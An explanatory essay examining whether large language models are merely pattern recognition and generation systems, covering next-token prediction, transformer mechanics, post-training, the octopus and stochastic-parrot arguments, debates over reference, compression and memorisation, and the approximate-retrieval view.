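# Are Language Models Pattern Recognition and Generation Systems?

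## What a language model does, and what "pattern recognition" can mean

A large language model is an artificial neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every word that might come next. Such models power ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which an automatic procedure adjusts until the model predicts existing text well. Further training then prepares the model for conversation and problem solving. Many people describe a language model as a system that recognises patterns in text and generates more text that fits them. Some mean this as a technical description and others as a dismissal, and whether they are right depends a good deal on what they are claiming.

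### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives "apple" as an example of a single token, and "un", "believ" and "able" as pieces. Developers fix the vocabulary, the list of possible tokens, before training. It has on the order of 100,000 entries, according to *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026).

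A language model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, written P(next token | all earlier tokens). *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for", after which a hypothetical model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and the remaining words less. A program then draws one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It generates text by adding the token to the end and running the model again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At zero, the program always takes the most probable token, and high values make the probabilities more nearly equal. The text a user sees therefore depends on such settings as well as on the learned probabilities. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026)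 attributes much of the blandness of chatbot prose to choices such as low temperature rather than to anything inevitable in the learned distribution.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes existing text, often trillions of words of it. At each position, the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability, as teaching slides from Vassar College (2025) explain. Suppose the text so far is "The keys to the cabinet" and the next token is "are". If the model gave "are" a probability of 0.8, the loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22. If it gave "are" only 0.1, the loss is −ln 0.1 = 2.30, about ten times as much. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller.

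A low loss at this point takes more than it seems to. The noun nearest to the verb is "cabinet", which is singular, so a model that made verbs agree with the latest noun would favour "is". Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, pointed out that any number of words can separate a subject from its verb, so looking back over a fixed stretch of words does not work either. To choose the verb reliably, a system has to find the subject. (It could get this one sentence right by having seen it, since linguists have printed it many times. The test is new sentences of the same shape.)

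In 2016, Linzen and colleagues studied an older kind of network. When trained only to predict the next word, it did worse than chance on the hard cases, and they concluded that such training was insufficient. Results from later models overturned that conclusion. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) tested eleven models trained only to predict the next token, using sentences such as "The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly was designed". The models' surprisal, which is the loss calculated with base-2 logarithms, averaged 5.5 bits for grammatical verbs and 11.3 bits for ungrammatical ones. These averages correspond to probabilities of roughly one in 45 and one in 2,500.

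### Inside the network

Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. It first replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers that starts out the same wherever the token occurs. A stack of layers then revises the vectors in turn. Within each layer, a mechanism called attention lets each vector take in a mixture of information from earlier positions, weighted by relevance in context. In the example, this means the model can use information from "keys" when it reaches the verb, even though "cabinet" comes in between. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and Millière and Buckner (2026) note in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that different heads can specialise in different relations, such as subject-verb agreement.

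After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. Each pass yields one token, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 passes. Because the number of layers is fixed, each pass allows only a fixed number of successive steps, however hard the question is. When a question takes more steps than that, the model has to generate more tokens.

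### Post-training and reasoning models

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Given a question, it may answer or add similar questions, since documents on the web contain both kinds of continuation.

Post-training makes the model usable. Developers fine-tune it on curated prompts with good responses. They also collect people's rankings of alternative responses and adjust the weights to make the preferred kind more probable. In a third method, reinforcement learning on checked answers, the model writes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can verify, such as a calculation with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. Training rewards the successful attempts by making their tokens more probable. Because the reward depends on the answer and not on matching existing text, training can reinforce any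 sequence of tokens that ends in a correct answer, including one that nobody has written before.

A reasoning model is a language model that post-training has taught to write a long chain of thought before answering. Millière and Buckner report that such models consistently outperform ordinary language models on reasoning tasks. A reasoning model generates text by the same mechanism as a base model, with one forward pass per token. It differs in what its training rewarded and in how many passes it makes before answering.

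Lin argues that fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it doesn't leave an unchanged predictor underneath. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, argue that the system's function has changed too. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy because its makers went on to develop it for play. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its makers designed it to displace water and seem never to have reworked the basic product for lubrication, so on this account its function is still only to displace water. Language models resemble Play-Doh, since developers have optimised them for answering questions and giving advice. This argument seems right, but it leaves open how well the models perform their new function and by what means.

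### What the description can claim

In its older technical sense, pattern recognition means assigning inputs to classes by regularities learned from examples. Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, describes the typical case, a network that has learned to label one set of images "train" and another "cherry". The corresponding sense of generation is sampling new items from a learned distribution. A language model combines the two at every step. It takes the text so far as input and assigns a probability to each of the some 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary, which serve as the classes. The sampling program then draws the next token from those probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin also use a language model as a classifier, by asking for the sentiment of the sentence "I like Jackie Chan" and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative"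 as the next token.

So in the technical sense the description is simply true. It also settles very little, because it would be true of any system, however capable, that learned from examples and answered by giving probabilities for tokens. People who argue over it usually have something stronger in mind, and they may mean any of three claims:

- **The training objective:** developers trained the model to predict the patterns of existing text.
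- **The mechanism inside:** the network works by responding to the likeness between its input and regularities in its training data.
- **The limits of ability:** a system of this kind cannot do certain things, such as reason or solve a truly new problem.

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring a model's limits directly from its training objective. The argument is that pretraining minimises next-token error, so the models only predict tokens and therefore cannot reason. Researchers dispute what the objective does imply, but any such implication needs its own argument.

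A framework from the study of vision helps distinguish these claims. Marr (1982), a neuroscientist, held that understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels, and used a supermarket cash register as an example. The computational level covers what the device does and why. The register adds because addition fits the rules for combining prices. The level of representation and algorithm covers how it adds, perhaps by using Arabic numerals, starting with the rightmost digits and carrying. The implementation level covers the physical parts. The register uses wires and transistors, but a child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies this framework to language models, placing the training objective at the computational level, representations and procedures at the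 algorithmic level, and circuits and artificial neurons at the implementation level.

Suppose two machines have the job of adding numbers below 100. One stores a table of all 10,000 pairs with their sums, and the other adds column by column and carries. They have the same objective, but only the first works by looking up stored answers. They also have different limits. The table has no entry for 347 + 268, while the carrying procedure extends to a third column and gives 615. A mechanism that only matches patterns might still be very capable if the patterns are abstract and combine freely, so a claim that a system only matches patterns could be true even if a claim about its limits is false.

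Marr described the levels as "coupled, but only loosely", and language models show some of this coupling. Ku and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. Counting works the same way for both numbers, so the training objective had affected the model's behaviour.

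Claims about limits also need to specify which system they cover. Lin gives the example of GeneGPT, a language model connected to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

### Two kinds of computation

The word "pattern" is too vague for claims about mechanism, and Shea's distinction between content-specific and content-independent computations is better. A computation is content-specific when the step from input to output is correct only because of what that particular input and output are about. For example, a model may learn to write "cat" after "Curiosity killed the", a step that doesn't help with any other sentence. A content-independent computation (Shea writes "non-content-specific") applies the same procedure whatever its inputs are about. The inference from "All sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" to "Abe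 flies" also works for trains or newly invented words. The distinction applies where patterns of activity in the network stand for something. At a lower level, every neural network multiplies and adds by uniform rules, but we can't infer from this which kind of computation it uses to reason about sparrows.

Subject-verb agreement could rest on either kind. A model might have learned noun by noun that "dog" goes with "barks" and "dogs" with "bark", or it might have a general procedure for matching any verb to its subject in number. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) leans towards the first explanation, because models do much worse on some complex sentences than on others, which suggests that they rely on specific patterns or surface heuristics.

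Studdiford and Misra (2026) tested this more cleanly in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*. They took two models that accept pictures as well as text, added vectors for an invented noun and its plural, and trained only those vectors. The captions for the two words were identical apart from the new word itself, so only the picture, which showed one creature or several, indicated which word was singular. Both models then chose the right verb form more often than chance, even with three distracting nouns between the new noun and the verb. The training captions had never paired the new words with a singular or plural verb, so co-occurrence between them cannot explain the result. Accuracy was still lower than for real nouns, which suggests that familiarity matters too. A mixture of the two kinds of computation would not be surprising, since modern networks have no strict division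 between them, according to *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* (2024).

### Performance and competence

Most evidence about how a language model works comes from its behaviour, which can mislead. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what a system is observed to do, from competence, the underlying ability. In one example of performance without competence, Linzen and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a sentence's verb was singular or plural from only the sentence's common nouns, in order. Its error rate was just 4.2%, because most sentences are easy, but rose to 46.4% when the last noun before the verb differed in number from the subject.

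Performance can also fail to reveal competence. English speakers know the agreement rule, yet they say "The key to the cabinets were rusty" more readily than the same sentence with "cabinet", and readers stumble over it less. Von der Malsburg and Padó found a similar effect in their models, where a plural distractor cut the surprisal of the wrong verb by 2.4 bits, though no model reproduced the human pattern on a different construction. Such errors by themselves don't show that models lack the rule, just as they don't show that people lack it. Scores can also depend on the form of the test. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes two models that scored significantly higher on nested agreement sentences when the prompt included eight examples, even though a prompt doesn't change a model's weights. Millière and Buckner recommend combining controlled experiments on new material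 with direct study of the network's internal workings.

### Four views

Researchers and critics who dispute the description take four broad views. Some argue from the training objective that models only imitate text, because a system trained on the forms of words produces likely sequences without grasping what they are about. Others think models work by retrieving and recombining what they have seen, and so expect them to succeed close to the training examples and fail far from them. A third view accepts that models match patterns but denies that this sets them apart, on the grounds that people reason in much the same way. The fourth is that training builds computations inside the model, including content-independent ones, that the word "pattern" does not explain.

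## The view that models only imitate text

A base model learns from text alone, and on this view text is only the form of language. The computational linguists Bender and Koller made the best-known argument for this view in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), where they held that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, however much text it processes.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller used "form" to mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or the bytes of a file. They used "meaning" for the relation between expressions and the intents people use them to convey. They represented this relation as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i a communicative intent, and defined understanding as the process of getting from e to i. The intents are about something outside language, such as the window in "Open the window!" Listeners have to infer much of the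 intent themselves. Someone who hears that a photographer asked a friend to "do a Napoleon" has to guess that the friend put a hand inside his coat. Text supplies only the expressions, so Bender and Koller argued that a learner has nothing from which to recover the relation between expressions and intents.

In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. It is extremely intelligent and good at statistics, but it knows no English and can't see the islands. After listening long enough, it can predict very accurately how B will reply to A. It also notices which words turn up in similar contexts and treats them as more or less interchangeable. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

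O copes well with small talk, which only has to hang together. Next, A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. O has no idea what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but the message resembles earlier ones about mangoes and nails, to which B often replied "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A may well accept the reply, but only because she supplies the sense herself. Finally a bear attacks A, who has nothing but some sticks and asks for help in making a weapon. To answer, O would have to connect the words with real sticks and bears and then invent something, and here it fails. (Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a model from 2019. It replied, "You're not going to get away with this!")

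The story supports two claims, that O lacks understanding and that O will eventually give itself away. The second is bolder. The philosopher John Searle had earlier imagined a person in a room who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by following a rule book. Searle granted that the answers could be perfect and denied only that anyone in the room understood them. Bender and Koller, by contrast, predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They reasoned that people always have new things to say, so O would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This assumes that a system without access to meaning can only memorise replies, not work them out.

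The prediction has held up poorly. Millière and Buckner report that language models now reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by conversation, and any current chatbot can give sensible advice about a bear and some sticks. These results don't refute the prediction, because a short test may miss differences between a machine and a person. But Bender and Koller had already considered how to respond to such a success. They discussed translation systems that learn from separate texts in two languages, without any paired sentences. They wrote that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, either this would seem to contradict their conclusion or it would mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. The second option preserves their claim about understanding, but the claim can then no longer be used to predict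 what a system will be unable to do.

The argument also covers fewer systems than people often suppose, because it concerns only training on string prediction. Bender and Koller allowed that a system might learn some meaning from text combined with photographs, or from data that mark how one passage bears on another. They also said that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub could not learn what the programs do when they run. Colleagues objected that the code includes unit tests, which list inputs and their expected outputs. Bender and Koller conceded that a learner equipped to recognise these tests would have partial grounding, meaning some connection between the symbols and what they stand for. Post-training now gives models much more information of this kind, including people's rankings of answers and the results of running code. In its strict form, the argument therefore applies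 to base models and not to the chatbots that most people use.

Bender and Koller also cited studies of how children learn language. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German from it, and infants learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart from brief contact with a speaker but not from recordings. These studies are good evidence about what children need, given how much language they hear, but weaker evidence about a learner that processes vastly more text than any child could.

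### Parrots, blurry copies and libraries

The phrase most people associate with this view, "stochastic parrot", appeared a year later in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). "Stochastic" means involving chance. The paper described a language model as a system that haphazardly stitches together linguistic forms from its training data, based on how likely they are to combine and "without any reference to meaning". Much of the paper is about the harm models can cause. Training text over-represents the views of privileged people, models reproduce those views, and readers trust the text because it is fluent.

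Bender, Gebru and colleagues are most persuasive when they explain that trust. When people talk, each side keeps track of what the other knows and intends. Readers do the same with a stranger's text, and they can't easily stop when the text has no author. They conclude that coherence is "in the eye of the beholder". In one example, GPT-3, a model from 2020, produced questions and answers about a Russian mercenary group, including a detailed military career for its leader. The output reads as if it were written by someone who knows the subject and wants to inform.

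Bender and Koller also relied on experiments in which models had passed tests of understanding by using shortcuts. BERT, an early transformer, did surprisingly well on a test about the structure of arguments. They reported that its score fell to chance when researchers added versions of the questions with one part negated, so that particular words no longer predicted the right answer. This is strong evidence that BERT used shortcuts on that test. It can't establish that every model succeeds this way, so the general claim depends on the argument about form.

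The octopus generalises, and Bender and Koller thought it could produce new sentences like those B used to send. The parrot comparison instead claims that a model stitches together sequences it has already met. That claim about mechanism could be false even if the argument about meaning were sound. Bender still holds the general view, and in *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna describe chatbots as machines for extruding synthetic text.

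The science fiction writer Ted Chiang offered a gentler comparison in The New Yorker's *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023). A JPEG is an image file made small by lossy compression, which discards some detail and later fills the gaps with estimates. Chiang wrote that ChatGPT keeps much of the information on the web in this approximate form, and that it makes false statements when it fills the gaps badly. Because it fills them with grammatical sentences, the result doesn't look blurry. Chiang compared this to Xerox photocopiers whose lossy compression produced numbers that were readable but wrong, which made the errors harder to notice than if the numbers had been blurred. His complaint is mainly about reliability and has little to do with communicative intent, and he concedes that the model holds a great deal of real information.

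Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans, who come from political science, psychology, statistics and sociology, also deny that models are best understood as minds, but they don't dismiss the models. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argued that large models let people use information that other people have accumulated. They compared the models to writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies, which together changed how whole societies work. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) called it a category error to think that the models will become self-motivated agents, and expected AI to matter in different ways than the inherited myths suggest.

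This claim is about the role that models play among people, and it leaves almost entirely open how they work. A library stores what people wrote, while a market combines the scattered knowledge of buyers and sellers into prices that none of them worked out. A technology for passing on culture could therefore do a great deal of computation, and someone could accept the comparison and still believe that language models solve new problems.

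### Whether the words refer to anything

Philosophers who reply to Bender and Koller mostly question their account of meaning. One reply draws on externalism, the theory that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's head. Saul Kripke held that a name refers through a chain of uses leading back to when someone first gave it. People can therefore use a name to refer to something while knowing nothing true about it.

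Mandelkern and Linzen applied this theory to language models in 2024. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give a version of their example in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025). Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. Her statement is false, because the proof was Gödel's, but it still refers to Peano, even though her only belief about him is wrong. Mandelkern and Linzen argued that a model can refer in the same way, because it learns from "forms with particular histories of meaningful use". On this account, the octopus could refer to coconuts without being able to pick one out in a pile of fruit.

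But Kripke added that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen replied that an intention to belong to a community of speakers can be enough. They saw no clear argument that models can have such an intention, or that they can't. According to Millière and Buckner's survey, Koch (2025) holds that a model's design takes the place of the intention, since it ensures that words continue to be used as before, and Pepp (2025) holds that mechanical repetition is enough.

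Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue instead from conceptual role, the idea that a word gets its meaning from its connections with other words and concepts. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful, although neither has a clear referent. Text is full of evidence about how such concepts connect, so a model could learn their roles without observing anything. The argument works best for abstract and logical words. Millière and Buckner note that the philosophical theory behind it originally required conceptual roles to link perception with action. Text-only models have neither in any straightforward sense. It is also unclear whether statistical connections between words amount to the inferential connections that the theory requires.

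Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject both replies with an argument from ambiguity. Suppose Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window. She believes it is an animal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would say that her statement is false, even though taking "bat" to mean a cricket bat would make it true. So her intention determines what she said. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all language, because any string of sounds could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and only its users' attitudes determine which one they are speaking. They argue that models have no such attitudes, even implicit ones, so models' outputs mean nothing.

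One of their reasons for denying models these attitudes is weak. They point out that the letters b-a-t receive the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about, but this is true only at the network's input. After a few layers, "bat" has different vectors in a sentence about caves and a sentence about cricket. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, cite studies in which such vectors captured relations between concepts much as people judge them. The different vectors mean that something inside the model distinguishes the two kinds of bat, though this isn't the same as intending to talk about one of them.

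A better argument for this view starts from an imagined community whose language has the same grammar and all the same statistics as English, but whose words mean very different things. A model trained on this community's text would learn the same weights and produce the same outputs as one trained on English, so meaning seems to make no difference to the model. An externalist can accept every step of this argument, though. If reference comes from the history of words, two identical models can refer to different things because they learned from different communities.

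Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the word "and" to argue against conceptual roles as a source of meaning. The role of "and" consists of simple rules that let a speaker infer the joined statement from its two parts, and either part from the joined statement. An electrical circuit can have exactly the same structure, with high and low voltages in place of truth and falsehood, but it doesn't express the concept of conjunction. So following the rules is not enough to express the concept unless the statements being joined already mean something.

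Lederman and Mahowald (2024) discuss a middle position, similar to the cultural-technology view, that compares a model to a photocopier. A photocopy keeps the book's meaning even though the copier intends nothing, and a model's outputs might similarly inherit meaning from its training text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a copy is meaningful only because copying preserves what the author meant, and that a model does not reliably do this. Lederman and Mahowald themselves raise another problem, which is that models appear to introduce new names, for example for the parts of a picture they have just drawn with typed characters, and no copier does this. To explain such cases, they suggest that a model may count as having intentions if attributing them to it is the most workable way to explain its behaviour.

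The dispute over meaning is unresolved, but it matters less than the papers' titles suggest. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people gain true beliefs and even knowledge from chatbots. They say readers give the text an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker produced it, much as they might read a sentence in an ant's trail. Accepting their whole argument would still give no reason to expect a chatbot's next answer to be wrong.

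### From "trained to predict" to "only predicts"

The argument from training is that developers trained the model to predict tokens, so that is all it can do. Van Dijk and colleagues take a clear statement of the premise from the computer scientist Murray Shanahan. On his account, someone who asks a model for the capital of the Netherlands is really asking which word is likely to come next, given the statistics of its training text. Shanahan did not conclude that models can do nothing more. In a later version, which Grzankowski and colleagues quote in their paper on next-token prediction, he called prediction an "engineering fact" about language models and found it noteworthy that prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems they have not seen before.

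Millière and Buckner find two mistakes in the redescription fallacy, which infers a model's limits from its training objective. It ignores post-training, which optimises the model for other things, and it treats the training objective as a complete description of what the model does. The second mistake matters more because it applies even to base models, which have had no post-training. Van Dijk and colleagues give the example of grammatical structure. Nobody trains a model to divide "The capital city of the Netherlands" into phrases, yet researchers have found such divisions in models' internal states, presumably because they help with prediction. Some inferences from a model's design are sound, however. Millière and Buckner accept that mathematical proofs can show that transformers are unable to perform certain computations without changes to the design or extra steps, but no such proof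 accompanies the claim that a model "only predicts tokens".

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, use the name "Justaism" for dismissing models as "just" some simple thing. They object that people who do this don't specify which critical capacity the models lack, or give evidence that they lack it. The objection is fair to the slogan but less fair to Bender and Koller, who named the missing capacity and argued at length that models lack it. Grzankowski and colleagues show how little the word "just" achieves by noting that a language model could equally be called "just" a number cruncher, since its operations are mostly linear algebra. Hardly anyone settles for that description, because it leaves out what the arithmetic is for. They think that describing a model only in terms of tokens also leaves out too much.

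They support this with a comparison from biology. On the gene's-eye view, which George Williams proposed and Richard Dawkins popularised, natural selection acts only on genes. Critics objected that genes work together in genomes and organisms whose organisation can't be worked out by looking at each gene separately. The philosopher David Hull therefore distinguished replicators, the units that get copied, from interactors, the units that interact with their environment and so determine which replicators succeed. Tokens correspond to genes, and sentences and paragraphs to organisms. Generating one token after another explains how a model assembles a paragraph but not how the paragraph comes to answer the question.

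They give the example of one model that has learned to answer questions about baseball and another that has learned to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so prediction alone can't explain why the first does well on questions about 1970s pitchers and badly on questions about whisking eggs. That is right, but someone who thinks models only imitate text can reply that the two models learned from different text. This reply explains why the models are good at different topics, but not how either can answer a question that nobody has asked before. To explain that, we need to know what the network learned. The biological comparison is a good reason to look for structure inside the networks, but finding it takes experiments on the networks themselves.

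The idea that predicting one token is a short-sighted task also turns out to be misleading. The probability of a whole document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A model that got every factor right would therefore generate whole documents with exactly the right frequencies. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends this to imperfect models. It proves that if some test can distinguish a model's k-token continuations from real ones, the model's next-token loss could be lower. Such a test might detect arguments that contradict themselves after a page, so these contradictions can count against the model even though the loss scores one token at a time. The theorem describes what low loss requires, and actual training may stop well short of it. A perfect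 imitation of human documents could still be called an imitation, but imitating a correct proof would involve producing one.

### What a model's origin is evidence for

A better version of the argument from training treats a system's origin as evidence about its nature, without claiming that the training objective proves anything. A person who reports being in pain usually is in pain. A language model's reports of pain are not evidence that it is in pain, because it learned from many human reports and would produce similar ones whether or not it felt anything.

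In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine this kind of argument in detail. They say that in some cases it aims to show that a mental explanation is superfluous because training already explains the behaviour. This works only if the two explanations compete and the one from training is better. They accept that the explanations plausibly compete in the case of reported experience, but reasoning is different. For example, a model learns to predict the word that follows "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", and predicting it can be a logic problem. Since the training task includes a great many such problems, the fact that a model was trained on it can't show that the model didn't learn to solve them.

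These cases differ in how much more probable the output is if the model has the ability or state in question than if it lacks it. For a report of pain, the two probabilities are nearly equal, because imitation produces the report either way. They are also nearly equal for the answer "mortal", since the syllogism is common in logic textbooks. For a correct solution to a long and unfamiliar problem, the first probability may be much higher than the second, because a system that only reproduced the look of solutions would nearly always get it wrong. So a model's origin is a good reason to discount some of its behaviour, but not all of it.

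*Deflating Deflationism* also objects that explanations from training are uninformative, because "it was trained to predict the next token" fits every output equally well and predicts none of them in advance. This objection goes too far, since the training objective affects behaviour in recognisable ways that someone who knew how the model was trained could have predicted. For example, GPT-4 counted more accurately when the right answer was a common number. The objection works against the general statement that a model was trained to predict the next token, but not against a hypothesis about how particular training data will affect particular answers.

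Bender, Gebru and colleagues made a stronger claim, that a model's history rules out understanding. They wrote that generated text can't rest on any model of the reader's mind because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". *Deflating Deflationism* replies that predicting what people write may well involve representing what they intend, and that post-training on people's preferences makes it more likely that a model represents what they want. Whether models do so is an empirical question, and ruling it out requires proving a negative. There is also little agreement on which histories are necessary for which mental states. The paper concludes that arguments from origin don't decisively refute the view that models have mental states. It recommends a modest position, open to attributing beliefs and desires to models in an undemanding sense but much more cautious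 about consciousness.

### Prediction as compression

Chiang's comparison with compression is, in one sense, mathematically exact. A compression program that uses a model's predictions can store a token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Storing "are" takes 0.32 bits if the model gave it a probability of 0.8, and 3.32 bits if the model gave it 0.1. Without predictions, storing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 16.6 bits. Added up over a document, these bit counts are the training loss in different units. Training a model to predict text better is therefore the same as training it to compress text better.

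Compression of this kind is lossless, so anyone who has both the model and the stored bits can recover the original exactly. Chiang was writing about the model without the stored bits. Nobody can recover more than an approximation of the web from that, so a JPEG seems a natural comparison. *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, replied that a JPEG is the wrong kind of compression. The post treats everything people have written as a random sample of what they could have written. Training removes the randomness, as a factory removes water from orange juice to make concentrate, and sampling puts randomness back. On this view, the model's output is a new sample from something like the process that produced the existing documents, rather than a degraded copy of them.

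The post connects this with Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. For data that follow a rule, the shortest program is usually one that applies the rule. The earlier table of 10,000 sums takes up far more space than the procedure of adding and carrying. A model trained to predict many sums with a limited number of weights might therefore do better by learning addition than by storing the answers. This is the main reason people who think that models compute rather than merely copy also like to talk about compression.

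But much of what people write follows no such rule. The birthdays of a thousand minor politicians, for example, can't be compressed into anything shorter than the dates themselves, so a model can only store them or guess. Chiang's description of a model filling gaps by interpolation fits these cases well, and it explains why a chatbot may give a plausible but wrong birthday. Large models can also store many sums. A low loss shows that a model has found some way to compress the text, which could be learning the rule, storing common cases, or some of each. To find out which it did for addition, one has to test it on sums that were not in its training text.

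## The view that models retrieve and recombine what they have seen

A person can believe that models work by retrieval and recombination without taking a position on meaning. This view is easier to test than the claim that models only imitate, because it implies that models will do badly on inputs very different from their training examples.

### A table of every conversation

The crudest version of this view treats a model as a giant lookup table. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described such a machine, now known as Blockhead, as a counterexample to the Turing test. It has a database of all possible exchanges, searches for whatever the user has typed, and sends back the matching reply. It could hold an intelligent conversation just by looking up replies, so Block thought that good conversation alone can't establish intelligence.

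Nobody could build Blockhead. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible inputs of just 20 tokens, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Nearly all of these inputs are gibberish, but leaving those out doesn't help much. If a writer had only ten sensible choices for each token, there would still be 10⁸⁰ sensible messages of 80 tokens, the length of a short email.

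A more modest idea is that a model stores its training text. For *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on strings of random tokens. Such strings follow no rule, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. Better predictions allow a string to be encoded in fewer bits, so the researchers measured memorisation by how many bits the trained model saved. As they added more strings, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (the parameters are mainly the weights). *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same method to a different family of small transformers and found only 0.78 bits per parameter. The constant evidently depends on the model and its training, but in both cases capacity grew roughly in proportion to size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026)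 gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter for earlier estimates.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits per token, far short of the 16.6 needed to store one without predictions. Models do memorise some passages word for word, but they can't have memorised most of their training text. This calculation extrapolates from much smaller models, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds or more to change the conclusion.

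Morris and colleagues trained models on real text and found that once the text exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorised less of particular passages and began to learn reusable patterns instead. They call this generalisation, by which they mean learning anything about the process that produces the text, which could be common phrases or the rules of arithmetic. The result shows that the models did not simply store all their training text, but it doesn't show how general the learned patterns are.

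Other researchers have checked whether models' outputs are new. They usually take every run of n tokens in an output, called an n-gram, and calculate the share that never occur in the training text. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) illustrates this with single letters, comparing the word "lloyd" with a tiny corpus that has no "y". One of its five letters is new, and so are two of its four pairs, two of its three triples and both runs of four. Almost any text is new if the runs are long enough. Gibberish is new as well, which is why *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) combines the share of new n-grams with a rating of quality. Millière and Buckner conclude from such work that models demonstrably produce novel outputs. A novel output can still be made of copied pieces, like a ransom note cut out of newspapers.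 These tests therefore refute the idea that models only copy, which is not part of the more serious versions of the view that they retrieve and recombine.

### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who works on automated planning, has developed the best-known of these versions. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) describes what models do as "universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns a stored record exactly, a language model reconstructs a probable completion word by word, mixing material as it goes. It may therefore garble even an answer that was in its training text. Kambhampati attributes both the creativity of models and their false statements to this process.

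He extended the idea to reasoning models in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, an essay from July 2026. There he places approximate retrieval "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He thinks that reasoning models are ordinary language models with more specific training and "no extra magic". The chain of thought fills the model's context with tokens that make a useful continuation more probable, rather as people mumble words to themselves to jog their memory. The words may help by being related to the answer, but they needn't state a valid argument. (He cites experiments in which models did well with wrong or meaningless chains of thought.)

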